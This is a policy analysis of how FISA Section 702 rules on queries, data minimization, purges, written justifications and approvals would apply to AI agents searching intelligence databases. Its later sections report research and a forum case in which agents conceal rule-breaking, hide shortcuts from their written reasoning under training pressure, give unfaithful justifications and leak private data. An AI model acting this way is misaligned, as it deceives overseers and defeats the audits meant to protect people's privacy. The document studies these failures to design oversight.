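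No published decision appears to apply this definition to an AI agent, so the answers below are inferences from its wording and from the participants-filter case. The hypothetical task is still to find out whether the foreign officer is recruiting the owner of the Ohio number.

The agent searches the database for the officer's email address. The search returns 4,000 messages, which the software saves in a temporary file, or cache. The search is clearly a query, since the address is a search term and the messages are unminimized. It is not a U.S. person query, because the officer is a foreigner abroad.

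**Filtering the saved results.** The agent then narrows the file to messages that mention the Ohio number. If the software searches the database again to do this, the step is clearly a query under NSD's reasoning, and the number makes it a U.S. person query. If the software reads only the saved file, a lawyer could argue that it is sorting rather than querying. That argument is weak if the file is on an FBI system, because the file is then also unminimized data in an FBI system. It would be even weaker under the reported 2026 ruling.

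Next, the agent searches the database by meaning, using embeddings instead of keywords, for messages in which someone offers an engineering student money for technical information. A court would probably call this a query because the agent's words still determine which messages come back, although one could argue that only keywords are "terms". It is harder to decide whether this is a U.S. person query. A request about "the doctoral student in Columbus who studies jet engines" may identify one American without a name or number, and a system that checks only for names and numbers would not label it a U.S. person query.

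**Re-ranking** is arguably a search. Suppose a similarity search returns 200 messages, and a second model scores them for relevance and passes the best 20 to the agent. Dropping the other 180 does more than sort the results, because it determines whose messages the agent will read. If the second model's scoring instruction names the phone's owner, it works much like the participants filter. Developers may overlook this step because re-ranking often runs automatically inside a search tool.

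When the agent summarizes the 20 messages already in its working text, it takes nothing new from the database, so this is probably not a query. That conclusion becomes arguable if the agent is told to summarize only what the messages reveal about Dan, the man who arranged the officer's meeting with the owner. The agent would then be using Dan's name to extract information about him from messages it retrieved for another reason.

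The summary may also still count as unminimized data. The March 2025 opinion quotes a rule under which data stays raw if an agency has processed it only enough for someone to evaluate it. A translation would probably qualify, but a summary that leaves out most of a message might not. The summary's status affects later searches and how long the agency may keep it.

An agent working on a new task might look up "Dan" in notes it saved a week earlier. If the notes contain unminimized data and are on an FBI system, this is clearly a query, even though the agent never opens the main database. If the software loads the whole notes file at the start of every task, the agent reads the same facts without using a search term, so the definition of a query may not apply even though the agent has read more.

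**Calling another agent.** The agent asks a second agent to find out who Dan is. The request itself retrieves nothing, but any searches the second agent runs in the database are clearly queries. If the log contains only the request and the answer, it will look as if the second agent answered without searching.

### Searches that nobody started by hand

An automatic search can also be a query. The FBI used standing alerts that automatically marked stored items containing raw Section 702 data, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted in March 2025 that running these alerts potentially involved queries. One alert, which was supposed to mark empty items, sometimes marked emails that had no message text but had information in their headers.

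The FBI switched off that alert in October 2024. It could not determine how much data the alert had caused it to keep too long, because its system did not distinguish markings made by alerts from other markings. The court thought the harm was probably small, since items that look empty contain little. An agent could leave a similar gap in the records if it worked under an analyst's account and the log recorded its actions as the analyst's.

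The same opinion describes an NSA system that automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency had selected for collection under Executive Order 12333, which governs much foreign intelligence work outside FISA. Analysts could run these searches without confirming that they met the query standard. The government acknowledged that the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, but argued that internal policies made up for the difference in practice. The court did not think the information it had received fully supported that conclusion, and it required more explanation, including whether the search terms could include Americans' identifiers.

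An agent could easily repeat this mistake by reusing a list of names from an earlier task. Even if the list was proper for that task, someone has to justify the names again if the new task falls under a different rule, and the log has to record where they came from.

### What an agent's log must hold

For every step in the table, the log should record the time, the agent and model version, the person responsible, the original task, the reason for the step, and an identifier for each message or note the agent received. An auditor would also need the details in the last column.

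| Step | Is it a query? | What else the log must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the officer's address | Clearly | The address, any limits such as dates, and the databases searched |
| Filter the saved file by the Ohio number | Clearly, if the software searches the database again; otherwise arguable | The number, its U.S. person label, and the search that produced the file |
| Search by meaning | Probably; the U.S. person label is arguable | The full request, the embedding model's version, and the cutoff for a match |
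| Re-rank the results | Arguable, if the model drops messages | The scoring instruction, and which messages the model kept and dropped |
| Summarize the messages | Probably not, unless the instruction singles out a person | The instruction, and the messages behind the summary |
| Look up Dan in saved notes | Clearly, if the notes hold unminimized data; arguable if the software loads the whole file | The name, if any, and the task that produced each note |
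| Ask another agent about Dan | The request is not; its database searches clearly are | The exact instruction, and a link to every search the second agent runs |

The embedding model's version matters because a new version may retrieve different messages for the same request. An auditor who reran last year's search could then get the wrong impression of what the agent had read.

The log should contain message identifiers rather than message texts, because storing the texts would create another collection of unminimized data. The intelligence agencies already have this problem with the software that monitors their employees' computers. The FBI told the FISC that its monitoring records probably include some raw FISA data, although it had not identified any.

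Storage should not be an obstacle. At the search rate assumed earlier, an agent that received 200 message identifiers per search would log about 1.7 million identifiers a day, or roughly 28 megabytes at 16 bytes each. Reading the log is much harder, and auditors would have to rely on samples or software.

An agency could log every step and require approval only for those that single out an American, whether by name, number or description. This would address a stronger objection to treating every step as a query, which is that the rules would become unworkable. If each re-ranking needed a lawyer's approval, analysts might go back to reading whole mailboxes, which would expose more Americans' messages. This approach would be stricter than the narrowest reading of the law, but it would cover the participants filter and most of the arguable steps above.

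Logging filters, re-rankings and memory lookups as searches would not necessarily inflate the public statistics. The official total counts each search term once, however often it is used, so one of each operation would together add only one to the total if the log linked them to the same term.

Developers will still overlook some routes to the data, as the FBI did. NSD's lawyers could watch FBI staff use the database, but an agent may have no screen to watch. The software that assembles the model's working text should therefore keep its own list of every message it adds. A message on that list with no matching entry in the query log would indicate a search that the developers had not thought to record.

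## Keeping, sharing and deleting what a search returns

Even if a search meets the query standard and appears in the log, the agency can still break the rules in how it handles the results. Minimization procedures govern how long it may keep the messages and with whom it may share their contents.

Each agency has its own procedures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the 2025 versions that September, along with the opinion approving them (ODNI, 2025). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found them very similar to the versions it had approved in September 2024. The few changes included common wording for the rules on lawyers' messages and the removal of some examples of what the CIA may keep indefinitely. The government said it would put those examples in policy documents and training. The 2024 text is therefore still a good guide to how the rules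 work.

### What the analyst must decide

Suppose an NSA analyst opens a message between the foreign officer and the owner of the Ohio number. Under *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), the analyst first checks whether the message is foreign, meaning that at least one party is outside the United States. The message must also be to or from a target, not just mention one. Finally, the analyst judges whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

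The NSA must promptly destroy a purely domestic message unless its director decides in writing to keep that particular message. It must also destroy a message about an American once someone can identify it as "clearly not relevant" to the purpose of the collection. Because of the word "clearly", the NSA can keep a message whose relevance is uncertain.

The usual limit is five years from the date the yearly certification expires, so a message collected on the first day of a one-year certification can be kept for six years. A senior official can extend the period for a whole category of messages. The NSA may keep an encrypted message for as long as it is trying to decrypt it, and the five years start on the day it succeeds. A message from 2025 that the NSA decrypted in 2040 could be kept until 2045.

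The rules for sharing are stricter. The NSA usually replaces an American's name with a generic term in its reports. It may give the name only to someone who needs it for official duties, and only if a further condition is met, such as that a foreign power may be targeting the American. So a counterintelligence officer could learn who owns the Ohio number, but a trade official reading the same report probably could not.

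Replacing names is easy to automate, but the rule also requires that nobody can reasonably connect the information with an identifiable person. A description like that of the doctoral student in Columbus could fail that test even with the name removed. An agent would need facts from outside the message to recognize that this combination of details is unusual.

It is also hard to judge which information about an American is necessary. The owner's debts may explain why the officer chose this person to recruit, but a sister's illness probably doesn't. In February 2025 the court found the procedures for a new certification on drug trafficking deficient, partly because they didn't tell staff how to distinguish necessary information about Americans from information that is only related. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff, the NSA and CIA procedures for that certification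 now highlight the difference. The court did not require the change for the three older certifications, because it expected collection under them to bring in less irrelevant material about Americans. An agent given only the older certifications' procedures would have to work out the distinction from the legal definition they cite.

The NSA also requires a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency shares it. The court has ordered the government to report promptly any change to this requirement and any case in which the NSA skipped the review. Under this rule, an agent could draft a report but not send it. The reviewer would need to see the underlying messages, because the draft alone does not show whether the agent masked the right people or left out a fact that changes the meaning.

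### How the NSA purges data

Sometimes the NSA should never have collected a message, for instance because it targeted someone without a sufficient reason. NSA procedures set out the steps that follow when NSD raises such a problem:

1. Within 10 business days, the NSA starts to identify everything it collected on the target and every report that used it. It puts the identifiers of this material on a Master Purge List, which limits further use.
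2. Within 90 days of the notice, it finishes this step.
3. NSD and ODNI decide whether the targeting was improper. If they take more than 60 days, NSD must explain the delay to the court.
4. If the targeting was improper, the NSA has 30 days to destroy the material and to revise or recall the reports. It tells the recipients that they may not use a recalled report for any purpose.

Identifying and destroying the material takes about four months if each step uses the full time allowed, and the list has to prevent use of the material until then. The NSA can take the identifiers off the list if the targeting turns out to have been proper. The list works only in systems that check it and only for copies that still carry the identifier.

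In a November 2015 opinion, the court dealt with information that an NSA purge had missed. The agency had kept it in internal management systems for more than four years after it should have been purged. The court objected both to the retention and to the government's failure to tell the court about it clearly. An engineer asked to delete intelligence data will naturally start with the databases that analysts search, and may not think of the systems that support them.

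### Why copies outlived their deadlines

The largest published failure of this kind began with an FBI software update in November 2020. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that a coding error apparently stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long. Some were collected under six Section 702 certifications from 2015 and 2016, and others under other parts of FISA.

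FBI staff opened 130,514 of these items after the deletion date, and the FBI shared information from them in 193 disseminations. The published figures do not show how many of these involved Section 702. By December 2024 the FBI had purged all but 380 items, which it still held because of lawsuits or unfinished recalls.

Staff opened only about 0.18 percent of the items, so most of the harm remained potential. But an agent can read much faster than people. At the rates assumed earlier, one search every ten seconds and 200 messages per search, it could read 72 million items in about 42 days. A failed deletion would therefore matter more if agents were searching the same database. The failure is also hard to notice for anyone searching the database, because a search returns some old messages along with the new ones.

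The FBI's automatic alerts for supposedly empty emails could also delay deletion. Its deletion software could treat any mark on an item as a sign that someone had reviewed it, and the FBI may keep reviewed items longer. An agent that labels every message "relevant" or "irrelevant" could delay deletion across a whole database in the same way. The deletion software would need to distinguish an agent's label from a person's decision to keep a message.

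Sharing raw data between agencies also creates more copies, and each agency handles its copy under its own procedures. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff, the FBI receives raw data on only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, which limits how much data an FBI error can affect. Finished reports are distributed more widely. In February 2025, ODNI told the court that the four agencies knew when they had to recall a report and how to respond to a recall. But ODNI was still investigating systems that are "not primarily repositories for reporting" but may contain recalled information, and the agencies were still working out how to reach recipients elsewhere.

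A purge can also start late because nobody reports the problem on time. The NSA has five business days to report that a target is in the United States or is an American. It missed that deadline 63 times from June to August 2024 and 889 times from September to November, after it began moving to a new reporting system. The notices in the second period were late by about 11 business days on average. The government said the move had delayed only the notices and had not caused more targeting errors, but late notices still delay NSD's review of the incidents.

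The official compliance rates would not reveal most of these failures. NSD and ODNI jointly assess the program every six months. The main figures in ODNI's *28th Joint Assessment* (2024) are error rates for NSA targeting and FBI queries, and neither measures whether an agency deleted data on time. The oversight board's staff put NSA targeting compliance at 99.82 percent or better from 2021 through 2024, a period when the FBI was keeping millions of items past their deadline. In a summary of two assessments, ODNI describes "a focused and concerted effort" by agency staff to comply. The record is consistent with that, since the coding error could cause harm without anyone acting in bad faith.

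The assessments also reach the public late. ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2024) covers June to November 2022 and came out in July 2025. The gap has since narrowed. The government finished the assessment for the second half of 2024 in February 2026.

### One purged message and its copies

An AI agent creates more places where data can survive a deletion. In this invented case, an agent working on the Ohio number reads a message in which the foreign officer writes, "Dan will introduce us on Saturday." The message is number 8841 in the database. Three weeks later the NSA learns that the officer had already flown to Cleveland when the agency collected the message. Its procedures treat the message as domestic, and the director does not authorize an exception, so the NSA has to destroy it.

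The agent's **working text** contained the message until the task ended. A model normally receives the whole working text again at every step. If the agent retrieved the message at step 5 of a 50-step task, the model received it at each of the remaining 45 steps. A system that logs every request in full would store 45 copies, unless the software shortened the text along the way. These copies are easy to find if the log records message numbers, or by searching for the message's text if they are word-for-word.

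The agent also saved a note in its **memory**: "Dan arranged the meeting between the officer and the phone's owner." The note shares only one word with the message, so a search for the original sentence would miss it. A search for "Dan" would find it, but might also return notes based on messages the agency is allowed to keep. Unless the software stored the number 8841 with the note, someone would have to read the notes and guess where each fact came from.

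The same problem arises when an agent has summarized 20 messages and one of them must be purged. The agency could delete the whole summary, but that would lose what the other 19 messages contributed. It could have the agent write a new summary from those 19, if it still knows which messages the first summary used. Deleting only the sentence that states the purged fact is riskier, because the fact may have shaped other sentences. An instruction to a second agent, such as "Find out whether Dan introduced anyone else to the officer," also contains the purged fact.

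**Search indexes** hold another kind of copy. An embedding is a list of numbers that can sometimes be converted back into something close to the original text, so the agency has to delete it too. Some index software hides a deleted entry at first and removes it only when it next rebuilds the index. The agent's notes may also have their own index.

The hardest copy to remove is one in a trained model. If developers use the agent's old sessions as **training data**, what the model learns from message 8841 is spread across billions of numbers, with no record to look up. Developers can train the model to stop repeating a fact, but they can't easily prove that the fact is gone. The reliable remedy is to go back to a version from before that training and retrain it without the message, which can be expensive. Keeping raw intelligence out of training data is much simpler.

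| Copy | Can the agency find it? | Can the agency delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the database | Yes, by its number | Yes |
| Working text | Yes, if the software saved the session | Yes; an unsaved session normally disappears |
| Logs with full text | Yes, by number or by text | Yes, but the audit record loses detail |
| Note in saved memory | Only reliably if it carries the number | Yes, once found |
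| Summary or instruction | Only reliably if it lists its sources | Yes; someone may have to rewrite it |
| Search index | Yes, if each entry carries the number | Yes, sometimes only after a rebuild |
| Backup | Usually, but slowly | Often only when the backup expires |
| Trained model | No | Only reliably by retraining |

Even if every copy of the message is deleted, the agent may already have used it to justify a search for Dan's email address, and that search may have returned messages that the NSA lawfully collected from other targets. The purge steps cover material from the improper targeting and reports that contain it, but they include nothing about search terms learned from that material. Nobody may use a recalled report for any purpose, so it would be consistent to stop using the search term too, but that is an inference.

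The NSA procedures give little support to the argument that an agent's notes are only a technical by-product. They let machines label and organize raw data as "processing", but that term excludes any step that, without human inspection, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for intelligence analysis. An agent that reads a message and decides to search for Dan appears to take such a step. The procedures also refer to internal rules under which the NSA keeps raw traffic only in authorized repositories, so a memory file with copied messages would have to be kept in one.

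An outside company that runs the model might hold some of the copies. The procedures already limit what a foreign government may do with raw material the NSA sends it for translation. That government may use the material only to help the NSA and may not make a permanent record of information about anyone in it. A contract with an AI provider could set the same limits, which would bar the provider from training on the material or keeping it in its own logs.

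### Tests of what agents disclose

Minimization also requires an agent to use and pass on only what a task needs. In *AgentDAM* (2025), Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues tested this with invented personal data. They gave agents tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. They also gave the agents background material about the user, which mixed facts the task required with private facts it did not. An agent failed if its actions on the site included an unneeded private fact.

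Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all disclosed such facts. A prompt explaining data minimization reduced the leaks. Asking a model questions about privacy gave a less realistic picture than watching it work. An agency should therefore be cautious about an agent that has only passed a written quiz on the minimization rules.

*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, is closer to the problem of saved notes. The model's memory holds more than 100 personal attributes for each invented user. The model writes messages for different tasks, and an attribute that is essential for one task is inappropriate for another. For example, a health condition belongs in a message to a doctor, but usually not in one to a landlord.

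The worst models revealed up to 69 percent of the attributes they should have withheld. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1 percent on a single task but rose to 9.6 percent across 40 tasks. It reached 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. A reviewer who found no leaks in one draft would therefore know little about whether the next draft had any.

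Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, since they tended to share everything or nothing. Sharing nothing is also a failure, because a warning that a foreign service is recruiting "a U.S. person" is of little use to the officer who has to protect that person, so the NSA's rules allow the name in such a case. A good test of minimization would count both wrongly masked and wrongly disclosed names.

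All these models have successors, so the rates do not describe current agents. The models also had to apply ordinary expectations about privacy rather than a legal procedure with listed exceptions. GPT-5's violations increased over many tasks, which is probably the most relevant result for intelligence work, because an agent with a long memory has more to reveal each time it writes.

### Deleting the data and keeping the log

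Auditors want a full record of what an agent read and did, while minimization requires the agency to delete much of what the agent read. The FBI ran into this conflict while repairing its coding error. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the FBI first purged the overdue items that nobody had reviewed. It kept the reviewed ones for a time, with access limited to technical staff, because it needed them to identify the reports it had to recall. If each report had listed the ID numbers of the messages it was based on, the FBI might have been able to find the reports without keeping the messages.

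Most of the conflict goes away if the agent's search log records message numbers instead of contents, as suggested earlier. After a purge, the log would still show that the agent read message 8841 on a certain day and used it in two notes and a report. The numbers should be arbitrary, because a number built from an email address would preserve information about a person.

Two parts of the log would still contain personal information. The law requires a record of every U.S. person search term, so if Dan is an American, his email address has to stay. The written reason for the search may also repeat what the purged message said, for example "The officer wrote that Dan would introduce them." The agent could write "See message 8841" instead, but after the purge an auditor could no longer check whether the message supported the search.

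The NSA's procedures partly address this by allowing the agency to depart from the ordinary rules to investigate violations, find data it must destroy, or audit queries. Once it no longer needs the data for these purposes, it must destroy the data as usual. For agents, a separate store could hold the messages cited in written reasons until the audit is complete. The Justice Department has 180 days to audit each FBI query labelled as a U.S. person query, which suggests a time limit for the store. A lawsuit could extend that limit, since the NSA's procedures also allow the agency to keep, under restricted access, data that the Justice Department says it must preserve for litigation.

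Such a store would be a tempting collection of sensitive messages, so its access rules would matter a great deal. The court found that the FBI had recently failed to enforce its training requirement for people with access to the computer-monitoring records. The court thought these records probably contained little raw data and did not reject the procedures, but it ordered the FBI to explain the failure and report on its progress. An agent's full logs would contain far more raw data than these records, which capture it only occasionally.

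Encryption could help with deleting exact copies. If the system encrypts each message with its own key and every stored copy stays encrypted, destroying that key makes all the copies unreadable, including those in backups. It would not erase the note about Dan, which the agent wrote in its own words. For that, the software would have to attach the source numbers when the agent writes the note and carry them into anything the agent later derives from it. Asking the model to list its sources would be less reliable because it could omit one, as the models in Chen's tests omitted rules from their summaries.

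An agency could test the whole arrangement by putting 100 invented messages, each containing an unusual fact, into a test copy of the database and letting agents work with them for a month. After purging the messages, testers would search the notes, indexes and logs for the facts and ask the agents about them. Even if they found none, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, assuming the 100 deletions were independent. The messages should vary in type and include emails and chats without attachments, because the FBI's error affected only those.

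## Written reasons, approvals and penalties

An FBI employee who wants to search Section 702 data for information about an American must write down a reason and get a lawyer's approval, and can lose access to the data for a careless search. These safeguards depend on people finding paperwork tiresome and worrying about their careers, but an AI agent has no career and can produce the paperwork in seconds.

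### How the written reason changed

Before 2019, FBI staff did not have to record why they searched for an American. An auditor who doubted a search had to ask the person who ran it, sometimes months later. When the FBI began requiring written reasons, it changed its search systems to hide any Section 702 content on the results page until the user gave one. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, users could type a reason or pick one from a drop-down list of common situations, such as a person in contact with a lawful target.

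That choice would fit the owner of the Ohio number from the earlier examples and the foreign officer's dentist equally well, because it includes no facts that point to foreign intelligence. In September 2021 the FISC called it "questionable how effectively" the list produced the statement of facts that the FBI's procedures required. That autumn the FBI made users type the specific facts behind each search.

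Users still typed their reasons for a search after it had run. NSD found several cases in which staff used workarounds to read the results without ever writing a reason. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that users could also look at metadata without giving a reason. In September 2023 the FBI closed both gaps by requiring the reason before the search.

| Period | What the user had to give | When |
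|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Nothing | – |
| 2019 to autumn 2021 | A choice from a list, or typed text | Before reading the contents |
| Autumn 2021 to September 2023 | Typed facts | Before reading the contents |
| Since September 2023 | Typed facts | Before the search runs |

The share of reviewed searches that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to under 1 percent in the year after RISAA. The inspector general thinks written reasons contributed by making people consider the standard before they search, but could not separate their effect from that of the other reforms. The earlier rates are also hard to compare with later ones because they come from samples of field offices.

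The requirement still covers only searches labelled as being about Americans. Some FBI witnesses wanted to extend it to all searches, while others feared the extra work. At least one mid-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search since June 2023. Its lawyers said the burden was reasonable, and its agents and analysts liked having "top cover" if anyone questioned a search later.

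### What approval catches and what it misses

RISAA allows either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve a U.S. person query. The FBI has accepted approvals only from lawyers since the law took effect in April 2024, and in 2025 its Deputy Director decided not to add supervisors for the time being. The user fills in a form, a lawyer approves it, and the user then types the lawyer's name and the date into the search system. An approval lasts at most 180 days.

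Most sensitive searches also need the Deputy Director's approval. These include searches for elected officials, political appointees, candidates, political organizations and the news media. Searches for religious organizations and their prominent members need only a lawyer's approval. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, told the inspector general that even if a search was legal, he considered whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He turned down a few requests, some because of how the search would look. The FBI does not track requests that are not approved, so nobody can review those decisions as a group. Some requests waited weeks or months.

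Among sensitive searches in the year after RISAA, NSD found none that failed the query standard, but nine lacked a valid approval. One user had correctly written on the form that seven searches concerned the news media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. A lawyer approved the form without reminding the user about the second approval, and the user never sought it. The user then failed to mark the searches as sensitive in the search system, so the system did not prompt for the missing approval.

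Another 49 searches lacked the required lawyer's approval, 23 of them in the first two months of the new rule. This suggests that at least some of the lapses happened because people were still adjusting to the rule.

Other failures happened after approval. Of the 68 labelled U.S. person queries that failed the query standard, 37 contained typing errors, 13 were too broad, and only 18 lacked sufficient facts. In 12 of the 13 broad queries, the lawyer had approved the search with limiters, such as a restriction to one type of case, and the user forgot to apply them. More careful lawyers would have prevented few of these failures, because a lawyer reads the request and not the search that the user later types.

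An agent would probably make fewer typing errors, but it could easily lose a limiter, such as an approved date range. In Chen's tests, agents broke rules that had dropped out of their shortened working text, and a limiter could drop out the same way. Software could prevent this by copying the approved term and limiters directly into the search.

### Penalties and the fear of "FISA jail"

In June 2023, after questions from Congress, the FBI introduced a scale of penalties for employees whose negligence leads to improper searches. It counts incidents over 24 months:

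- After the first incident, the employee loses access to FISA data until they have repeated their training and had individual sessions with a lawyer.
- After another, the employee must also watch an NSD review, and a lawyer must approve all their searches for between two weeks and a year.
- After a third, the employee loses access while a senior official decides whether they should ever get it back.

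Suspected reckless or intentional misconduct goes to the FBI's Inspection Division. Since July 2024, employees who approve improper searches can face consequences too.

By 18 November 2024 the FBI had ruled on more than 800 matters and found negligence in six, with no employee found negligent more than once. Five of the employees had failed to apply the standard thoughtfully, for instance by running searches that their training had specifically warned against. The sixth had labelled an American's search term as foreign so as to read the results without writing a reason. The FBI referred one other employee to the Inspection Division over searches that were marked as not sensitive although they were for members of the media.

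Fewer than 1% of matters ended in a finding of negligence. But some cases took months, and the FBI could suspend an employee's access in the meantime. Several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues spoke of "FISA jail". Others mentioned the long approval form and repeated questions from auditors. One view was that the "juice is not worth the squeeze" because many searches return nothing.

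None of the users the inspector general interviewed said they were reluctant to run searches themselves; they had only heard about such reluctance from colleagues. This is weak evidence either way, because people may not want to tell an inspector that they avoid part of their job, and a few stories can spread widely in an office. The FBI, NSD and the inspector general have not analysed why searches declined.

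Sensitive searches, which get the most scrutiny, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the oversight board's staff. This increase fits poorly with a lasting fear of penalties. The FBI had not studied it either, but thought operational needs and greater familiarity with the rules were likely causes. A few large investigations could also explain it.

If staff do avoid searching, privacy may not benefit. The Justice Department told the board's staff of anecdotal evidence that some FBI employees read through messages by hand instead, which exposes more messages than a narrow search would. Reviewers could measure the problem by sampling closed cases and counting the proper searches that nobody ran.

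### What a reason is worth when a model writes it

This question may soon arise at the FBI even without agents. The Bureau's internal auditors developed a training tool called Query Assistant, which scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. Its developers were exploring machine learning to help users write their justifications.

A person who has to type specific facts to justify a search may realize that there are none. Much of the rule's value probably comes from making the person think, and that is lost if a model writes the justification for them. An agent that writes its own reasons might benefit similarly, since a model can work through a problem by writing. But in workplace tests by Lee and colleagues, agents often wrote down a rule and then broke it.

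A model's reason is also weaker evidence for an auditor, because a model that writes well may produce a convincing reason even for an improper search. As an invented example, suppose 95 percent of employees with a proper basis for a search can write a convincing reason, but only 40 percent of those without a proper basis can. A convincing reason then multiplies the odds that the search was proper by 95/40, or about 2.4. If a model can write a convincing reason in 99 percent of proper cases and 97 percent of improper ones, that reason multiplies the odds by only 99/97, or about 1.02.

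### Whether the reason matches the cause

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint at the answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, in 41,832 runs on multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of explanations that cited it as an influence ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models.

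The rate of acknowledgment also depended on which text Young searched. A count of keywords found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text, which they write before answering, but in only 28.6 percent of their answers. A reason in a search log is more like an answer, since the agent writes it for someone else to read. An auditor would therefore want the thinking text too, although it may repeat raw intelligence that the agency later has to delete. The exact percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

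*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead deleted one step of the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the steps changed the answer when deleted. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was between 74 and 88 percent on five of six tasks. Some of the tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive, were easy enough that a model may not need to write anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

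Training can make the mismatch worse. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, using a small training run separate from any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the rate at which the model mentioned its shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

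Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. An agency could produce the same effect by rewarding agents during training whenever auditors accepted their reasons. Rewarding proper searches without scoring the written reasons would be safer.

Concealment can also appear outside such an experiment. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. The model wrote in its thinking text that a rule applied and that it could refuse. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user and gave plausible justifications. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but here too the thinking text included what the answer left out.

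### Making a model's reason checkable

The query standard concerns what the searcher relied on at the time, so true facts that support a search are not enough if the model didn't rely on them. A model that decides to search and then looks for supporting facts would be doing what the FBI did when it defended its searches for arrested protesters.

Part of the solution is to require the agent to cite specific records in its written reasons. An auditor has nothing to check in a reason like "The number is relevant to a counterintelligence investigation." If the agent instead writes "In message 8790, the officer asks the number's owner for engine drawings," the auditor can check that claim in a minute and use the log to see whether the agent had read the message before it asked to search.

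This proves that the agent had the fact, but not that the fact influenced the request. To find out, testers could give the agent the same case file without message 8790 and see whether it still requests the search. If it does, and writes a different reason, the message probably did not lead to the original request. Testers would not need to run the search, so they could repeat this many times without exposing anyone's messages.

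Designers can also make a search's approval depend on its written reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. An agency could impose a similar constraint from outside the model. One agent would write the reason, and a separate checker that saw only the reason and the messages it cited would decide whether the search could go ahead. An unstated motive could still affect what the first agent asked for, but it could not by itself get a search approved. The checker would need to test the reason against the cited messages, because a model that judged only the prose would be easy to persuade.

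### Approving a million searches

The FBI's lawyers have time to read the requests they now receive. NSD counted about 9,000 labelled U.S. person queries in the year after RISAA, or about 25 a day. At the five minutes per request assumed earlier, reading them all would take about 757 hours, less than half of one lawyer's working year.

If 100 agents each ran one search every ten seconds, they would run a million searches in about 28 hours. If only a tenth of those searches used an American's name or number, a lawyer who spent five minutes reading each request would need 8,333 hours, or more than four and a half years of working time. Lawyers under that much pressure would probably start to approve requests without reading them properly.

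They could approve plans instead of single searches. For the Ohio number, a plan might allow the agent to:

- search for the number in the officer's messages from March to June
- search the same messages for anyone whom a message names as having arranged a meeting between the two
- add at most three people this way, with a cited message for each
- continue for 30 days, and return to the lawyer for anything else.

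This would cover a search for Dan, who arranged the meeting, but not for the members of his running club. A lawyer who spent 30 minutes on each of 200 plans, with 50 searches per plan, would cover 10,000 searches in 100 hours. Reading the same searches one at a time, at five minutes each, would take 833 hours.

The FBI already has some experience with approving searches in groups. According to the oversight board's staff, it ran 3,486 searches in batch jobs in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024. The few improper ones since September 2023 generally occurred because the lawyer and the user misunderstood each other about what the approval covered.

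But a lawyer who approves a batch can see every name on the list, while a plan covers people nobody has identified yet. RISAA requires approval before each U.S. person query, so agents probably could not use such plans for Americans without a change in the law. This is an inference from the statute's text, and no court appears to have considered the question.

A mistaken plan would also repeat one error across many searches, as a mistaken batch does. For more than three years, the FBI searched for people named in homicide reports, and an approved plan could have made that practice look official. A lawyer could reduce this risk by reading the first 20 searches under each new plan before the agent continues. If 10 percent of a plan's searches were improper, and the errors were independent, the chance that the lawyer would see at least one improper search would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.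 With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance would be about 18 percent, so this check would catch most badly designed plans but miss many slightly flawed ones.

Sensitive searches are still few enough for a person to approve each one. There were 839 in 2025, or two or three a day, and an agency could forbid AI agents to run one without approval. The approver could also reject a search that is legal but unwise, which is the kind of judgment Abbate described.

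### What replaces a penalty

The FBI's threshold of three incidents in 24 months would not work for an agent. An agent that ran 8,640 searches a day with 99.9 percent compliance would reach its third violation in about eight hours. An agency would need a limit based on the rate and seriousness of violations. It would also have to combine the violations of all copies of a model with the same instructions and tools, because a replacement copy would behave the same way.

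Withdrawing access works as well on software as it does on people. The agency could then roll the agent back to an earlier version. The rollback should cover its instructions, saved notes and tool settings, since the fault may lie there and not in the model. Before regaining access, the agent would have to pass tests based on the searches it got wrong, with names and details changed so that it could not pass by recognizing the old cases. A lawyer could then approve all its searches for a time, as the FBI's rules already require for employees after a repeated incident.

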